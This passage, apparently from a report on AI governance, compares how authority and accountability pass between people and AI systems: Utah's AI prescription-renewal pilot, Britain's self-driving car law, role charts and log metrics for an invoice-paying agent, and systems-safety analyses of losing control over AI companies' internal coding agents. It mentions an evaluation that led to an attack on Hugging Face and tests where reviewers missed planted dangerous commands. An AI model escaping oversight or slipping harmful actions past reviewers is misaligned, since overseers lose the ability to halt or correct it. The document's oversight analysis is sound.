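The risk also varies between drugs. Five of the 192 are in the class that prevents blood clots. If the first 250 patients were spread evenly over the list, with one drug each, only six or seven would be taking one of those five. Seven cases without a problem give an upper bound of about 35 per cent on the rate of problems, which is very weak evidence of safety. A threshold for each class, as Becker's reported, would have been much better evidence.

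Another 1,000 clean cases in phase two would lower the overall bound to 3/1,250, or 0.24 per cent. If physicians check only a tenth of those cases, the bound falls only to 3/350, or about 0.86 per cent. For 100,000 renewals, these bounds correspond to 240 and about 860 possible serious errors. In phase two, medicines go out before anyone reviews the renewals, so collecting the extra evidence carries some risk to patients.

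To tell from these bounds whether the AI is worse than a physician, the state would also need to know how often physicians make serious errors when they renew the same drugs.

### Liability and the objections from physicians

A physician's name can appear as the prescriber on a prescription renewal that the AI authorised. Utah's licensing division has agreed not to take action against physicians merely for being named, provided they had no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider. This protects them from being blamed for the AI's decision, at least as far as licensing goes.

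Doctronic is responsible for monitoring and operating the service, and must cover claims against the state that arise from it. The agreement leaves injured patients' legal remedies intact. But in its terms of service, Doctronic declared that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A patient who renewed one medicine a month at the reported price of $4 would pay $24 in six months, so her cap would be $200.

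In May 2026 the state proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for the AI, but that doesn't settle whether the company is liable. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't resolved this, mostly because nobody has asked them to yet.

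Many physicians object to the pilot itself. On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board signed a letter asking the state to suspend it immediately. They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after it was made (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused because a physician was reviewing every renewal. That is a good reason for phase one, but the board was also worried about later phases. The American College of Physicians (ACP) accepts that phase one includes physician review but objects to letting the AI approve renewals without it. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, argues that renewal is not low-risk paperwork, since a patient may have developed side effects or need a laboratory test.

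The state has a stronger argument when it compares the AI with existing practice. Covering clinicians often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. By one estimate, 22.1 per cent of adults in the state have no primary care provider, and some of them may go without medicine if nobody renews their prescriptions.

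However, the memorandum concedes that missing records matter most in chronic care, which the pilot covers. It recommends encouraging patients to share their health records or see a clinician by video, without making either compulsory. It also proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and adding checks for several other drugs. For example, patients on apixaban would answer questions about bleeding before each refill, and any worrying answer would send the case to a physician.

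The board can only advise, so it could not suspend the pilot itself. The board and the state have since set up a joint working group.

### A driver who need not watch the road

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 regulates a handover from software to a person that may take only seconds. The Secretary of State must authorise a car before it can use a self-driving feature under the Act. The car must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching it in case they need to step in. A company known as the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how the car drives.

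While an authorised feature is engaged, the user-in-charge is the person who sits where she could control the car but isn't controlling it. She doesn't have to monitor the driving. If the car needs her to drive, it issues a transition demand for her to take control by the end of a transition period. The Act also provides for vehicles without a user-in-charge, such as driverless taxis.

The Act requires this period to be long enough for her to prepare and take over, but doesn't set a length in seconds. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime and be able to cope if she doesn't respond. Under a separate international standard, United Nations Regulation 157 on automated lane-keeping, a car whose driver doesn't respond normally waits at least ten seconds after the demand before it starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which it slows down and stops. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about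 313 metres in ten seconds.

| Moment | Who controls the car | Criminal liability for the driving | Compensation for injured people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before she engages the feature** | The driver | The driver | The driver, usually through her insurer |
| **While the feature drives** | The car | The user-in-charge is immune; the company may face regulatory penalties | The car's insurer |
| **During the transition period** | The car, until she takes over | She stays immune until she takes over or the period ends | The car's insurer, until she takes over |
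| **After the period ends** | The person, or the car if she hasn't responded | The person, even if she hasn't responded | Depends on whether she or the car was driving |

The rule on insurers comes from an earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. An insurer that has paid can claim against whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The user's immunity covers only offences that arise from how the car is driven, so she still has to make sure the car is insured.

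Suppose the car issues a demand at 8:00:00 with a ten-second period, and she is asleep. If it crosses a solid white line at 8:00:06, she has committed no driving offence, but if it does so at 8:00:14, she could have. The car has real authority over the driving at both moments, but she is accountable only at the second. The law itself creates this mismatch between authority and accountability. It may be justified as a reason for her to stay ready, though the threat of prosecution has no effect once she is asleep.

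The Act became law on 20 May 2024, but only its general provisions took effect immediately. Ministers bring the main parts into force in stages through regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, with small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026. On that timetable, no driver can yet rely on the user-in-charge's immunity.

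### Counting cases and counting seconds

Utah's threshold of 250 patients is meant to help show whether the AI is good enough to act without prior approval, but those patients may all have simple cases. A transition period gives one person time to get ready, though a driver may still not have looked up after ten seconds.

The closer British counterpart to the 250 patients is the authorisation of the car, which comes before anyone uses the feature. The Act requires the government's safety principles to aim for authorised cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Utah has no equivalent standard and collects much of its evidence while the service is running. Patients get the service sooner and the state gets data about real use, but it has to decide on each expansion with less information.

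| Question | Doctronic, phase one | Doctronic, phase three | Car driving itself | Car after an unanswered demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may act?** | A physician, on the AI's proposal | The AI | The car | The user, who must now drive |
| **Who acts?** | The AI, then the physician | The AI | The car | The car, until it stops or she takes over |
| **Who must check?** | The physician, every time | Physicians, for a 5–10 per cent sample | Nobody in the car | The user |
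| **Who answers for the result?** | Doctronic, and possibly the physician | Doctronic, though no court has tested this | The self-driving company | The user, in criminal law |
| **What record remains?** | The AI's log and the physician's review | The AI's log, with a review for the sample | Vehicle data | Vehicle data, which must include the time of the demand to settle who is liable |

### Taking authority back

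Authority moves from physicians to the AI after a set number of patients, but no set number of errors automatically moves it back. The Utah office can demand a plan to fix a breach of the agreement, change the safeguards, or end the agreement at any time and for any reason. If it ends the agreement, Doctronic loses its protection from enforcement. These powers depend on someone noticing a problem and deciding to act, as OpenAI's on-call staff could have done in June 2026. Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, returns to manual approval automatically after a fixed number of blocked actions.

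In phase three, physicians could easily miss a decline in the AI's performance. If the AI handled 2,000 renewals a month, for example, and physicians reviewed 5 per cent, they would see 100. If the rate of serious errors then tripled from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, the AI would make about six a month instead of two. A month's sample would have about a 26 per cent chance (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰) of including at least one. Over six months the chance would rise to about 84 per cent, but by then the AI would have made about 36 serious errors.

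Besides sampling, warnings can come from patients and pharmacists, who can ask for human review, and from Doctronic, which has to report complaints and any harm it learns about. The state could also write a return rule into the agreement, such as going back to phase one for any class of drug in which a renewal causes serious harm. Bad luck would sometimes trigger such a rule, but a false alarm would only take up some physician time and delay patients.

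In Britain, a transition demand returns control of a single car to a person for the rest of a journey. It doesn't address a fault that affects every car of the same model. For that, the Automated Vehicles Act lets the government suspend, vary or withdraw the authorisation, but an official must decide to do so. The EU's AI Act similarly requires that people be able to stop a system but sets no error rate at which they must.

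### Dynamic Authority Reversal

A more general scheme for such handovers appears in *Human–AI Handovers* (2026), a preprint from March that has not gone through peer review. It proposes a framework called Dynamic Authority Reversal, for work in which the lead passes back and forth within a single decision. There are four states:

- **Human-Leader:** the person decides and the AI advises.
- **AI-Leader:** the AI proposes an action and carries it out unless a person overrides it. People monitor.
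- **Co-Leadership:** they share authority under explicit rules for combining their judgements.
- **Mutual Override:** either can stop or reverse the process, because a risk or an ethical limit has been breached.

A decision moves between states when the AI predicts better than people by a defined margin, when the case needs judgement about its context, when the possible harm exceeds a limit, or when a legal or ethical rule requires a person to decide.

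The threshold for leaving a state differs from the one for entering it (hysteresis), which stops the lead from switching back and forth between the AI and the physicians. For example, an AI might take the lead once its error rate is 2 percentage points below the physicians', and lose it only when the advantage drops below 1 point. "Safe-exit timers" force a human review after a maximum time in any state. A log called the Reversal Register records the state, the trigger, the people and systems involved, and the explanation given.

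The preprint opens with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave massive overdoses to at least six patients between 1985 and 1987. Its operators trusted the displayed readings and had no signal that the machine had entered an unsafe state. The case is a good argument for making transitions visible, as Britain's transition demand does. The framework as a whole has less support because no one has yet tested its ten propositions.

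It describes a single renewal in Utah fairly well. In phase one a physician leads, and in phase three the AI leads until a complex case or a safety concern returns the decision to a physician. It doesn't describe the move from one phase to the next, which changes who leads in all later cases. The four triggers don't include a patient count. The closest trigger is better prediction by the AI, but that requires a defined margin, which the agreement lacks.

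The British law fits these states less well. People monitor the AI in the AI-Leader state, but the user-in-charge role exists so that the person in it doesn't have to. The car keeps making all the driving decisions until that person takes over, so the transition period doesn't match Co-Leadership either. The period resembles a safe-exit timer, but there is no guarantee that a person will respond when it runs out.

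The sleeping driver at 8:00:14 is the hardest case for the framework. The Reversal Register links each decision to whoever holds authority at the time, so it would record the AI as leading even though the law held the driver liable. To describe this case, the register would need a separate entry for who was accountable and when that changed.

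## Charting who decides: role charts, function allocation and logs

No statute sets when the invoice firm's agent may pay a supplier or when the clerk must take over, so the firm has to decide this and write it down. Several methods can help, all starting with a list of tasks or decisions. They record different facts about the people and software involved, so a problem that is obvious with one can be missed with another.

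### The RACI chart

A RACI chart is a table with tasks down the side, people across the top and letters in the cells. R (responsible) marks whoever does the work, and A (accountable) marks whoever answers for the outcome. C (consulted) marks people who give input, and I (informed) marks people who only need to know. Managers usually allow only one A per task, so that nobody can shift the blame to someone else.

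*Facilitating Trustworthy Human-Agent Collaboration in LLM-based Multi-Agent System oriented Software Engineering* (Ronanki, 2025) adapts the chart to teams that include AI agents. The manager lists the tasks, the people and agents, and the legal constraints. She picks out the tasks that agents could do, checks that the agents are competent at them, and assigns the letters. She then designs the workflow, checking both the letters and the workflow against the legal constraints. An agent may be responsible for a task only if a person is accountable for it.

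The invoice firm's chart might look like this:

| Task | Finance manager | Clerk | Accountant | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the payment limit | A, R | C | I | – |
| Match invoices to orders | A | I | – | R |
| Pay invoices below the limit | A | – | I | R |
| Pay invoices at or above the limit | I | A | I | R |
| Compare payments with the bank statement | A | – | R | – |

Every task has one A, and a person is accountable wherever the agent is responsible. However, Ronanki defines "accountable" more strictly than most managers do. The accountable person must delegate the task and also validate the outcome before anyone marks the task complete. The clerk does this for large invoices, at least formally. Nobody does it for the 800 small ones, because payment goes out as soon as the agent has matched them.

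On that definition, the manager's A for small payments is wrong and the agent shouldn't be making them. The firm could abandon automatic payment, but that would defeat the purpose of the agent. More sensibly, it could adopt a looser definition, under which the manager answers for small payments as a group and somebody checks a sample. The firm would then have to say who takes the sample, a question nobody would have noticed under the usual definition.

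These charts are easy to get wrong. Ronanki requires an accountable person for any task whose output the agents influence. But in the worked example, on planning a software project, two agents give input on the product roadmap and nobody is marked accountable (A). The example is also hypothetical, and one of its agents did not exist at the time. Ronanki presents the framework as work in progress, with testing planned but not yet done.

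### An inventory of decision rights

An inventory of decision rights lists decisions instead of tasks and shows who may make each one, up to what limit and on what evidence. Whoever compiles it goes through the workflow and notes every point where software can change a record, send a message or move money. They work from the agent's instructions, its system permissions and the firm's written policy, which may well conflict.

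Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, offers a template called a delegation contract, an internal record with no legal force. It has separate boxes for reading records, filling in fields, triggering further steps, contacting outsiders, committing money and changing master data such as a supplier's bank details. Holmström wants a separate decision about each because an agent that does one of these well may do another badly, even when the two look alike on the screen.

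The contract also names an owner and sets out prohibited actions, the evidence the agent needs before it acts, and when it must stop. For the invoice agent, one entry might read: "Before proposing a payment, confirm that we have not paid this supplier the same amount in the past 60 days." That check would probably have caught the $9,400 duplicate, but a RACI chart has no place for conditions like it.

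Holmström's best point is that changing the design of a screen often shifts authority. In the article's main example, an agent drafts replies to customers' billing questions and an employee decides what to send. If somebody adds a button that sends the draft with one click, the employee's job description stays the same, but accepting the draft becomes by far the easiest option. An inventory compiled from job descriptions would miss this change, so whoever compiles it should sit beside the employee and watch them work.

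The article is conceptual and reports no trial. It limits the proposal to recurring workflows in which an agent's output can become an action, so tidying up a memo would not require a delegation contract.

### What Singapore and the World Economic Forum ask firms to assign

Singapore published its first guidance for organisations that use agents on 22 January 2026, according to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). The current version, 1.5, is dated 20 May and was updated on 5 June. *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), warns in this version that agents may complicate assignments of responsibility that are tied to a fixed workflow. This is a fair criticism of RACI charts, which assume that the tasks don't change.

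IMDA asks firms to define who is responsible for what, both internally and among their suppliers. Firms should also decide when a person must approve an action, especially one that is high-stakes or irreversible. IMDA's examples include payments above a preset amount. Firms should regularly audit whether this oversight still works, and version 1.5 adds that they should monitor how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond.

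A case study in the framework shows one way to choose the approval points. Dayos, a company that sells AI automation, scored each type of request to its own IT department on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

- Password resets and similar requests make up 60 per cent of the total. The agent handles them with the user's confirmation, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks.
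- Another 30 per cent, such as failed connections between systems, go to an engineer, who must approve the agent's proposed fix.
- The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

The invoice firm never asked the question about realistic review when it gave the clerk 200 invoices and ten hours. The case study reports savings of $121,000 a year in licence fees but no error rates, and Dayos was testing its own product.

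The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook produced with the consultancy Capgemini, asks for a named owner for each of five decision rights. The invoice firm could fill in about half of them:

| Decision right | Owner at the invoice firm |
|---|---|
| Define the agent's role and scope | Finance manager |
| Grant and expand its authority | Finance manager, by changing a setting |
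| Assess and accept the risk | Nobody in particular |
| Supervise consequential events | The clerk for large payments, nobody for small ones |
| Approve material changes in capability, access or context | In practice, whoever edits the agent's instructions |

The firm would record its answers in an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile for each workflow. The profile covers the agent's purpose, working context and authority, the technical controls, test evidence, a log of incidents and changes, and sign-offs. It also includes a register of consequential events. The entry for a large payment would record why the payment matters, whether anyone can reverse it, who approves it and where to send a doubtful case.

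Under the playbook, the person who deploys the agent remains accountable for its outcomes in the workflow, while supervisors such as the clerk operate the checkpoints. The finance manager would therefore answer for the duplicate payment even though the clerk approved it. This is fairer than the firm's current arrangement, because the manager designed the approval step.

A separate risk owner must approve the agent's initial authority and any expansion of it. In a small firm the finance manager may hold both roles, and her second signature would then add a record but no second opinion. The playbook draws on workshops and interviews with practitioners, and doesn't compare firms that used the profile with firms that didn't. The World Economic Forum expects to revise it.

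### Methods from human factors research

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, had to divide work between pilots and autopilots long before organisations used AI agents. Three of their methods cover things that role charts leave out.

**Function allocation analysis.** In *Measuring Human-Automation Function Allocation*, Pritchett, Kim and Feigh (2014) looked for mismatches where one party carries out a function and another is responsible for its outcome. These mismatches create extra work because the responsible party has to monitor the one that acts.

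The analyst lists the functions, notes who performs each one and who answers for it, and marks those where the two differ. For each mismatch, she then works out what monitoring is needed and whether the person accountable has the time and information to do it.

Suppose the clerk needs one minute to read an invoice, a minute and a half to compare it with the order, and two minutes to look for earlier payments. A proper check then takes four and a half minutes, so 200 invoices take 15 hours, but she has only ten. The firm could have found this shortfall with simple arithmetic before it switched the agent on.

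The analysis also exposes a weakness in the month-end check. The accountant compares the firm's payments with its bank statement, but a duplicate payment appears in both, so the two agree. The RACI chart correctly shows the accountant as responsible for this check, but the check can't detect this kind of error.

**Interdependence analysis.** Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, start from what each task requires and ask who could perform it and who could support the performer. The analyst breaks a task into the abilities it needs. For each ability, she rates how well one party could perform alone, and whether another party's help would be impossible, useful or essential. Part of the result for the invoice firm might be:

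| Ability needed | Agent as performer | Clerk as supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Read the amount and order number | Good, except on smudged scans | Could improve reliability |
| Notice an earlier payment for the same goods | Unable with its present data | Could help, if her screen showed earlier payments |
| Know that the goods arrived damaged | Unable | Essential, if the warehouse tells her |

The result is a set of design requirements. In this example, the clerk needs to see the payment history and needs a way to tell the agent about damaged goods before it pays. A RACI chart would list the agent as responsible for matching in all three rows, whether or not it could do the job.

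**Cognitive work analysis** is a family of methods for studying demanding work. One part, the analysis of social organisation and cooperation, maps functions to the people or machines that can carry them out. The analyst draws a grid of functions against situations and marks in each cell which people or machines can act.

For the invoice firm, the situations might be an ordinary week, the clerk's holiday and a failure of the payment system. In an ordinary week the clerk approves large invoices. If nobody is authorised to approve them during her holiday, the grid has an empty cell. In practice somebody will approve them anyway, perhaps by borrowing her password, and the log will then attribute those approvals to the clerk even though she was away.

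The evidence for these methods comes from other fields. Pritchett and her colleagues worked with simulated flight decks, and Johnson's team used its method in a competition for simulated rescue robots. Both settings have a fairly stable set of functions, whereas an invoice agent may do something new after someone edits one line of its instructions. The analyst would then have to repeat the analysis.

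### Six modes of human-agent work

Wulf, Meierhofer and Hannich (2025), in *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services*, sorted the ways technical support staff can work with AI into six modes, based on who owns each activity and what causes it to pass from one party to the other. The cause could be a fixed step in the workflow, the AI's uncertainty, or a supervisor's decision to step in. The six modes are shown here with invented invoice examples.

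| Mode | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-augmented | All the work, with suggestions from the AI | The clerk matches invoices while software suggests orders |
| Human-in-command | Approves or changes each proposal | The clerk approves payments of $5,000 or more |
| Human-in-the-process | A fixed task within an automated workflow | The clerk telephones new suppliers to confirm bank details |
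| Human-in-the-loop | Takes over when the AI is unsure | The agent refers a smudged invoice to the clerk |
| Human-on-the-loop | Watches and may intervene | The manager watches payments and can stop one |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | Nothing | The agent pays invoices under $5,000 |

Asking what causes a handover shows a weakness in the invoice firm's process. The agent passes invoices to the clerk based on the amount, not on doubt. It sends a smudged $4,000 invoice that it can barely read straight to payment, while the clerk spends three minutes on a clear one for $6,000. The firm could add the human-in-the-loop mode for doubtful small invoices, but this works only if the agent can tell when it is likely to be wrong.

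The boundaries between modes are less clear than they appear in the table. Wulf and colleagues illustrate human-in-the-process with a manager who must approve a technician's visit, which looks much like human-in-command. They say that running without human involvement requires accuracy above 95 per cent. At 95 per cent, the invoice firm would get 40 of its 800 small payments wrong each month. Whether that is tolerable depends on how large the errors are and whether anyone finds them.

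Wulf and colleagues describe their material as four cases but list only three platforms, from Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow. They worked from public documents, mostly written by the vendors and their partners, and did not observe anyone using the software. The six modes are therefore a reasonable vocabulary for what such products offer, but not evidence of how support staff spend their day or which mode leads to fewer mistakes.

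### Raising the payment limit

If the finance manager raises the automatic payment limit from $5,000 to $10,000, the clerk handles 100 invoices instead of 200, and the agent pays the other 100 without asking anyone.

Raising the limit from $5,000 to $10,000 does not change the RACI chart or anyone's job title. The agent is still responsible for payments below the limit and the manager is still accountable for them, while the clerk is still accountable for payments at or above it. If the chart had stated the limit, only that figure would have changed.

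The firm has to redraw the chart with quantities to show what moved. The version below assumes that invoices under $5,000 average $1,000, those from $5,000 to $10,000 average $7,000, and larger ones average $20,000.

| | $5,000 limit | $10,000 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices the agent pays alone | 800 | 900 |
| Value of those invoices | $0.8 million | $1.5 million |
| Invoices the clerk approves | 200 | 100 |
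| Value of those invoices | $2.7 million | $2.0 million |
| Clerk's time for each, in ten hours a month | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Who can refuse a $9,400 duplicate before payment | The clerk | Nobody |

The number of invoices that the agent pays alone rises by an eighth, but their value nearly doubles. A manager who reported only the number would make the change look small.

The change could still be an improvement. The clerk now has six minutes for each invoice, and a full check takes four and a half. If her screen also shows earlier payments, she could properly examine the 100 largest invoices for the first time. She has lost formal authority over $700,000 of payments a month but may have gained real authority over the other $2 million. But if the manager notices that she has half as many invoices and cuts her hours to five, she will be back to three minutes for each, and the firm will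 have lost one check without improving the other.

Accountability for the middle 100 invoices also moves on the chart, from the clerk to the manager, who should bear it because she made the decision. An auditor might still hold the clerk accountable, because everyone at the firm knows the clerk as the person who deals with big invoices, and $9,400 is likely to seem like a big invoice.

The decision-rights records handle this change better than the role chart does. Holmström's template has a field for the maximum dollar value, so the new limit would mean a new version of the contract. The World Economic Forum treats any expansion of an agent's authority as a controlled change that needs new test evidence and fresh sign-off. Before raising the limit, the manager would have to show how the agent had performed on invoices between $5,000 and $10,000. The clerk's reviews of those invoices provide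 some evidence, but its value depends on how carefully the clerk checked them.

### Reading authority from the logs

Charts show the intended arrangement, while logs contain traces of what people and software did. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between an agent's authority, meaning which decisions it may make, and its autonomy, meaning how independently it makes them in practice.

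Four simple measures cover most of what the invoice firm needs. The figures assume two of the clerk's four monthly changes were to invoices between $5,000 and $10,000.

| Measure | How to calculate it | $5,000 limit | $10,000 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share reviewed** | Invoices a person reviewed ÷ all invoices | 200 ÷ 1,000 = 20% | 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10% |
| **Override rate** | Invoices the person changed ÷ invoices reviewed | 4 ÷ 200 = 2% | 2 ÷ 100 = 2% |
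| **Time per review** | Median time from opening an invoice to deciding | At most about 3 minutes | At most about 6 minutes |
| **Errors found later** | Wrong payments discovered afterwards ÷ payments made | Depends on who looks | Depends on who looks |

(The times assume that she spends roughly the same time on each invoice.)

The override rate doesn't change, so a manager who watched only that number would conclude nothing had happened. But the share reviewed falls by half, and when measured by value it falls from 77 to 57 per cent.

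Even when the limit stays the same, the clerk's 4 changes in 200 invoices could reflect careful or careless review. Let q be the share of the agent's proposals that are wrong and d the share of wrong proposals that the clerk catches. If she never changes a correct one, then

override rate = q × d

The log shows only the agent's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the clerk catches. A logged rate of 2 per cent could therefore mean that the agent errs in 2 per cent of cases and the clerk catches every error, or that the agent errs in 10 per cent and the clerk catches a fifth of the errors.

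In the second case, 16 of the 196 invoices the clerk left unchanged are wrong. An accountant who re-checks 50 of the 196 at random should find about four of these, and the chance of finding none is below 1 per cent. At four and a half minutes per invoice, the re-check takes less than four hours. The accountant must be able to see earlier payments, because if she uses the clerk's screen, she will miss the same duplicates the clerk did.

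Waiting for errors to turn up is cheaper but much less reliable. A supplier will complain within days if the firm pays too little, but may say nothing if the firm pays twice. The month-end comparison doesn't catch duplicates either, so the count of later errors may be low only because nobody looked for them.

Time per review helps a little in judging whether the clerk read the invoices. If she approved 160 of them in under five seconds each, she can't have read them. A long time proves less, because she may have left the invoice open while doing something else.

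The surest way to measure d is to plant invoices with known errors, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. The World Economic Forum similarly recommends regular exercises using cases with known answers, as well as rotating the approvers.

Some firms may prefer a single number to four. Trumpler and colleagues propose an autonomy score built from two rates. The initiative rate (IR) is the share of tasks that the agent created for itself. The consultation rate (CR) is the share on which it asked an outside party, such as a person, for information or approval. The score is

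AS = w₁ × IR + w₂ × (1 − CR)

where the firm chooses the weights w₁ and w₂, which must add up to 1. If each invoice counts as one task, raising the limit cuts the consultation rate from 0.20 to 0.10. With equal weights, the score rises by 0.05. That is a small movement for a change that nearly doubles the money the agent pays out alone, because the score gives a $90 invoice the same weight as one for $9,000.

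Trumpler and colleagues tested the score in 240 runs of the beer distribution game, a supply-chain simulation. They gave the agents instructions for five levels of independence, ranging from "the user should be in charge" to having the user only watch. The scores still averaged 0.83 and few were low, which suggests that the autonomy level in an agent's instructions is a poor guide to its behaviour. Higher scores went with lower costs for the distributor but higher costs for the retailer, so a high score is neither good nor bad in itself.

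In those runs, the simulated user approved every request, which kept the experiment simple. But an agent gets the same consultation rate whether it consults a careful expert or someone who approves everything. The rate measures how often a person had the formal authority to decide, so the firm still needs the re-checks to find out whether that person had any real authority.

Whatever it measures, the firm should log the payment limit in force each day and what the clerk's screen showed. Otherwise, an auditor who later finds a $9,400 payment with no approver can't tell whether the agent exceeded the limit or followed a new one.

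### Evidence from working agents

None of the charting proposals described here comes with a test showing that organisations using it on working agents miss fewer errors than others. The Dayos case comes closest to real use, but it is one company's account of its own system. Farrag and Saber's Accountability Event Map covers real coding agents, and two people mostly agreed on how to categorise part of it, but neither fact shows that having a map makes a firm safer.

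The evidence for the log measures is somewhat better. A study by He and colleagues tracked the share of changes reviewed at a real software company, and Anthropic measured how often testers caught planted commands. Neither tested whether firms that monitor these measures make better decisions about their agents.

A firm could run a small test of its own chart by having two people chart the same workflow separately and mark the interfaces where they think an error is most likely to get through. If they disagree on, for example, who approves a $7,000 invoice, the firm learns that this authority is unclear before it spends money on re-checks. The firm would then re-check a sample of cases from every interface. If the errors cluster where the two people expected, the charts are worth keeping up to date.

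## Finding gaps in control: STECA, STPA and FRAM

A role chart starts from a list of tasks, so it can't reveal a task that nobody thought to list. If nobody at the invoice firm has the job of suspending the agent when it starts making mistakes, the chart probably has no row for that task. Safety engineers have methods for finding such gaps. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies three of them to an AI company whose staff use a coding agent on the company's own software.

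The company is a composite, so the findings don't describe any particular company. Carlucci and colleagues built the composite from the published safety frameworks and reports of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and from laws such as SB 53, a Californian statute on the most advanced AI models. They assumed reasonable safeguards: people normally review the agent's code before it joins the shared codebase, other software monitors the agent, and at least some agents work under restrictions.

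They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. Under this definition, a manager who keeps every formal power to stop the agent can still lose control of it by acting too late.

Carlucci and colleagues chose not to use older techniques, such as fault tree analysis, because these trace an accident back to a part that failed. No part failed when the invoice firm made its duplicate payment. The agent applied its matching rule correctly, the screen displayed what its designers had chosen, and the clerk's button worked.

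### STECA: reading a description for missing people

System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) starts from a concept of operations, a document that describes how people intend to run a system. The analyst turns the description into a table where each row lists a controller (the person or software that acts), a control action, the thing acted on, and the feedback the controller gets about the effect. If the document doesn't provide an entry, the analyst records the gap as a finding instead of guessing.

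Suppose the invoice firm's policy contains the sentence "Automatic payments will be suspended if errors become frequent." It produces this row:

| Controller | Control action | Acts on | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody named | Suspend automatic payments | The agent | None: nobody has the job of counting errors |

The sentence sounds like a safeguard, and its grammar hides the fact that no one has to do anything.

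AI companies don't publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from the companies' public sources. It produced 21 rows and 15 controllers, six of them human roles and the rest software. They raised about 50 points on whether the arrangement was complete and consistent. The sources are fairly detailed on how a company restricts and monitors its agents, and most of the points there concern whether the safeguards are sufficient, for example whether people can review enough code to keep up with the agent. The sources give much less detail on who writes the policies and who coordinates the work.

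Four control actions had no named executor:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources the agent may use;
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use of the model, and writing quarterly summaries of it;
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model when confidence in it falls;
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

SB 53 requires both the risk assessment and the incident reports, so the company has to answer to the state for them. But an outsider can't tell who inside the company has to do the work. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that the company may well have assigned each of these jobs without publishing it.

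They also found an imbalance in the power to deploy a model. An executive-level safety officer may authorise temporary internal use before a full audit is complete, but the sources name nobody with the matching power to narrow the deployment. In another row of their table, however, the same officer may "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment in general, so the remaining gap is that the sources name nobody to pull back a model that people are already using.

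That power is still an important one to leave unassigned. For example, it was unclear who at OpenAI had the right to halt the evaluation that later led to the attack on Hugging Face. Widening a deployment also tends to have supporters, since somebody is waiting to use the model. Whoever narrows it has to interrupt users' work, possibly over a false alarm, so people may easily leave the decision to someone else.

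Similarly, the sources describe software that controls access, limits commands, tests code and restricts where the agent can work, but they don't identify who writes its rules. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so they can miss a gradual loosening of these rules across many changes. The courier's outdated price allowance at the invoice firm was a loosening of this kind.

In a second pass, the analyst compares what the description requires with outside evidence, such as research or whistleblowers' accounts, and marks each requirement "evidenced", "violated" or "unknown". Each "unknown" becomes something to ask the company to disclose.

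STECA tests the description, so a firm can pass it by improving its paperwork. The invoice firm could fill the blank by adding "The finance manager suspends automatic payments", but never send her the error counts she would need to decide when to suspend them.

### STPA: four ways to get a payment wrong

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) examines how a named controller could still fail. The analyst lists the losses to avoid and the hazards, which are conditions that could lead to those losses. The analyst then draws a diagram with control actions pointing down and feedback pointing up. Each controller in the diagram has a process model, which is its set of beliefs about what it controls. Finally, the analyst works out when each control action would be unsafe and what could cause that.

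For the invoice firm, the losses might be paying money it didn't owe and having a supplier stop delivering. The finance manager is at the top of the diagram, followed by the clerk and then the agent. The control action to examine is "release payment", which belongs to the clerk for invoices of $5,000 or more.

| How the action becomes unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The clerk is on holiday, nobody releases a valid payment, and the supplier stops deliveries |
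| Wrongly given | The clerk releases $9,400 for an invoice the firm has already paid |
| Mistimed | The clerk releases $12,000 on Tuesday and learns on Friday that the goods arrived damaged |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The clerk approves a $6,000 monthly lease payment, which continues after the firm has returned the machine |

The last row applies only to actions that continue over time. A single bank transfer, for example, can't stop too soon. Carlucci and colleagues left this category empty for all seven control actions in their model.

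On Monday the warehouse opens the delivery, finds that the goods are damaged and records this in a spreadsheet, which it sends to the finance department every Friday. On Tuesday the agent matches the invoice to the order and proposes the payment. The clerk has the authority to refuse it and would do so if she knew about the damage. But in her process model the goods are fine, and nothing on her screen shows otherwise.

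Let d be the time from the discovery of the damage until the clerk hears of it, r the time she needs to act, and w the time from the discovery until the payment goes out. She can stop the payment only if

d + r < w

Here d is four days and w is one, so she can't stop it however quickly she works. The firm could shorten d by having the warehouse record damage where the clerk's screen will show it the same day. It could also lengthen w by holding each payment until after the next Friday report. If the supplier allows 30 days to pay, that may cost nothing. Training the clerk more or adding a second approver would change neither d nor w.

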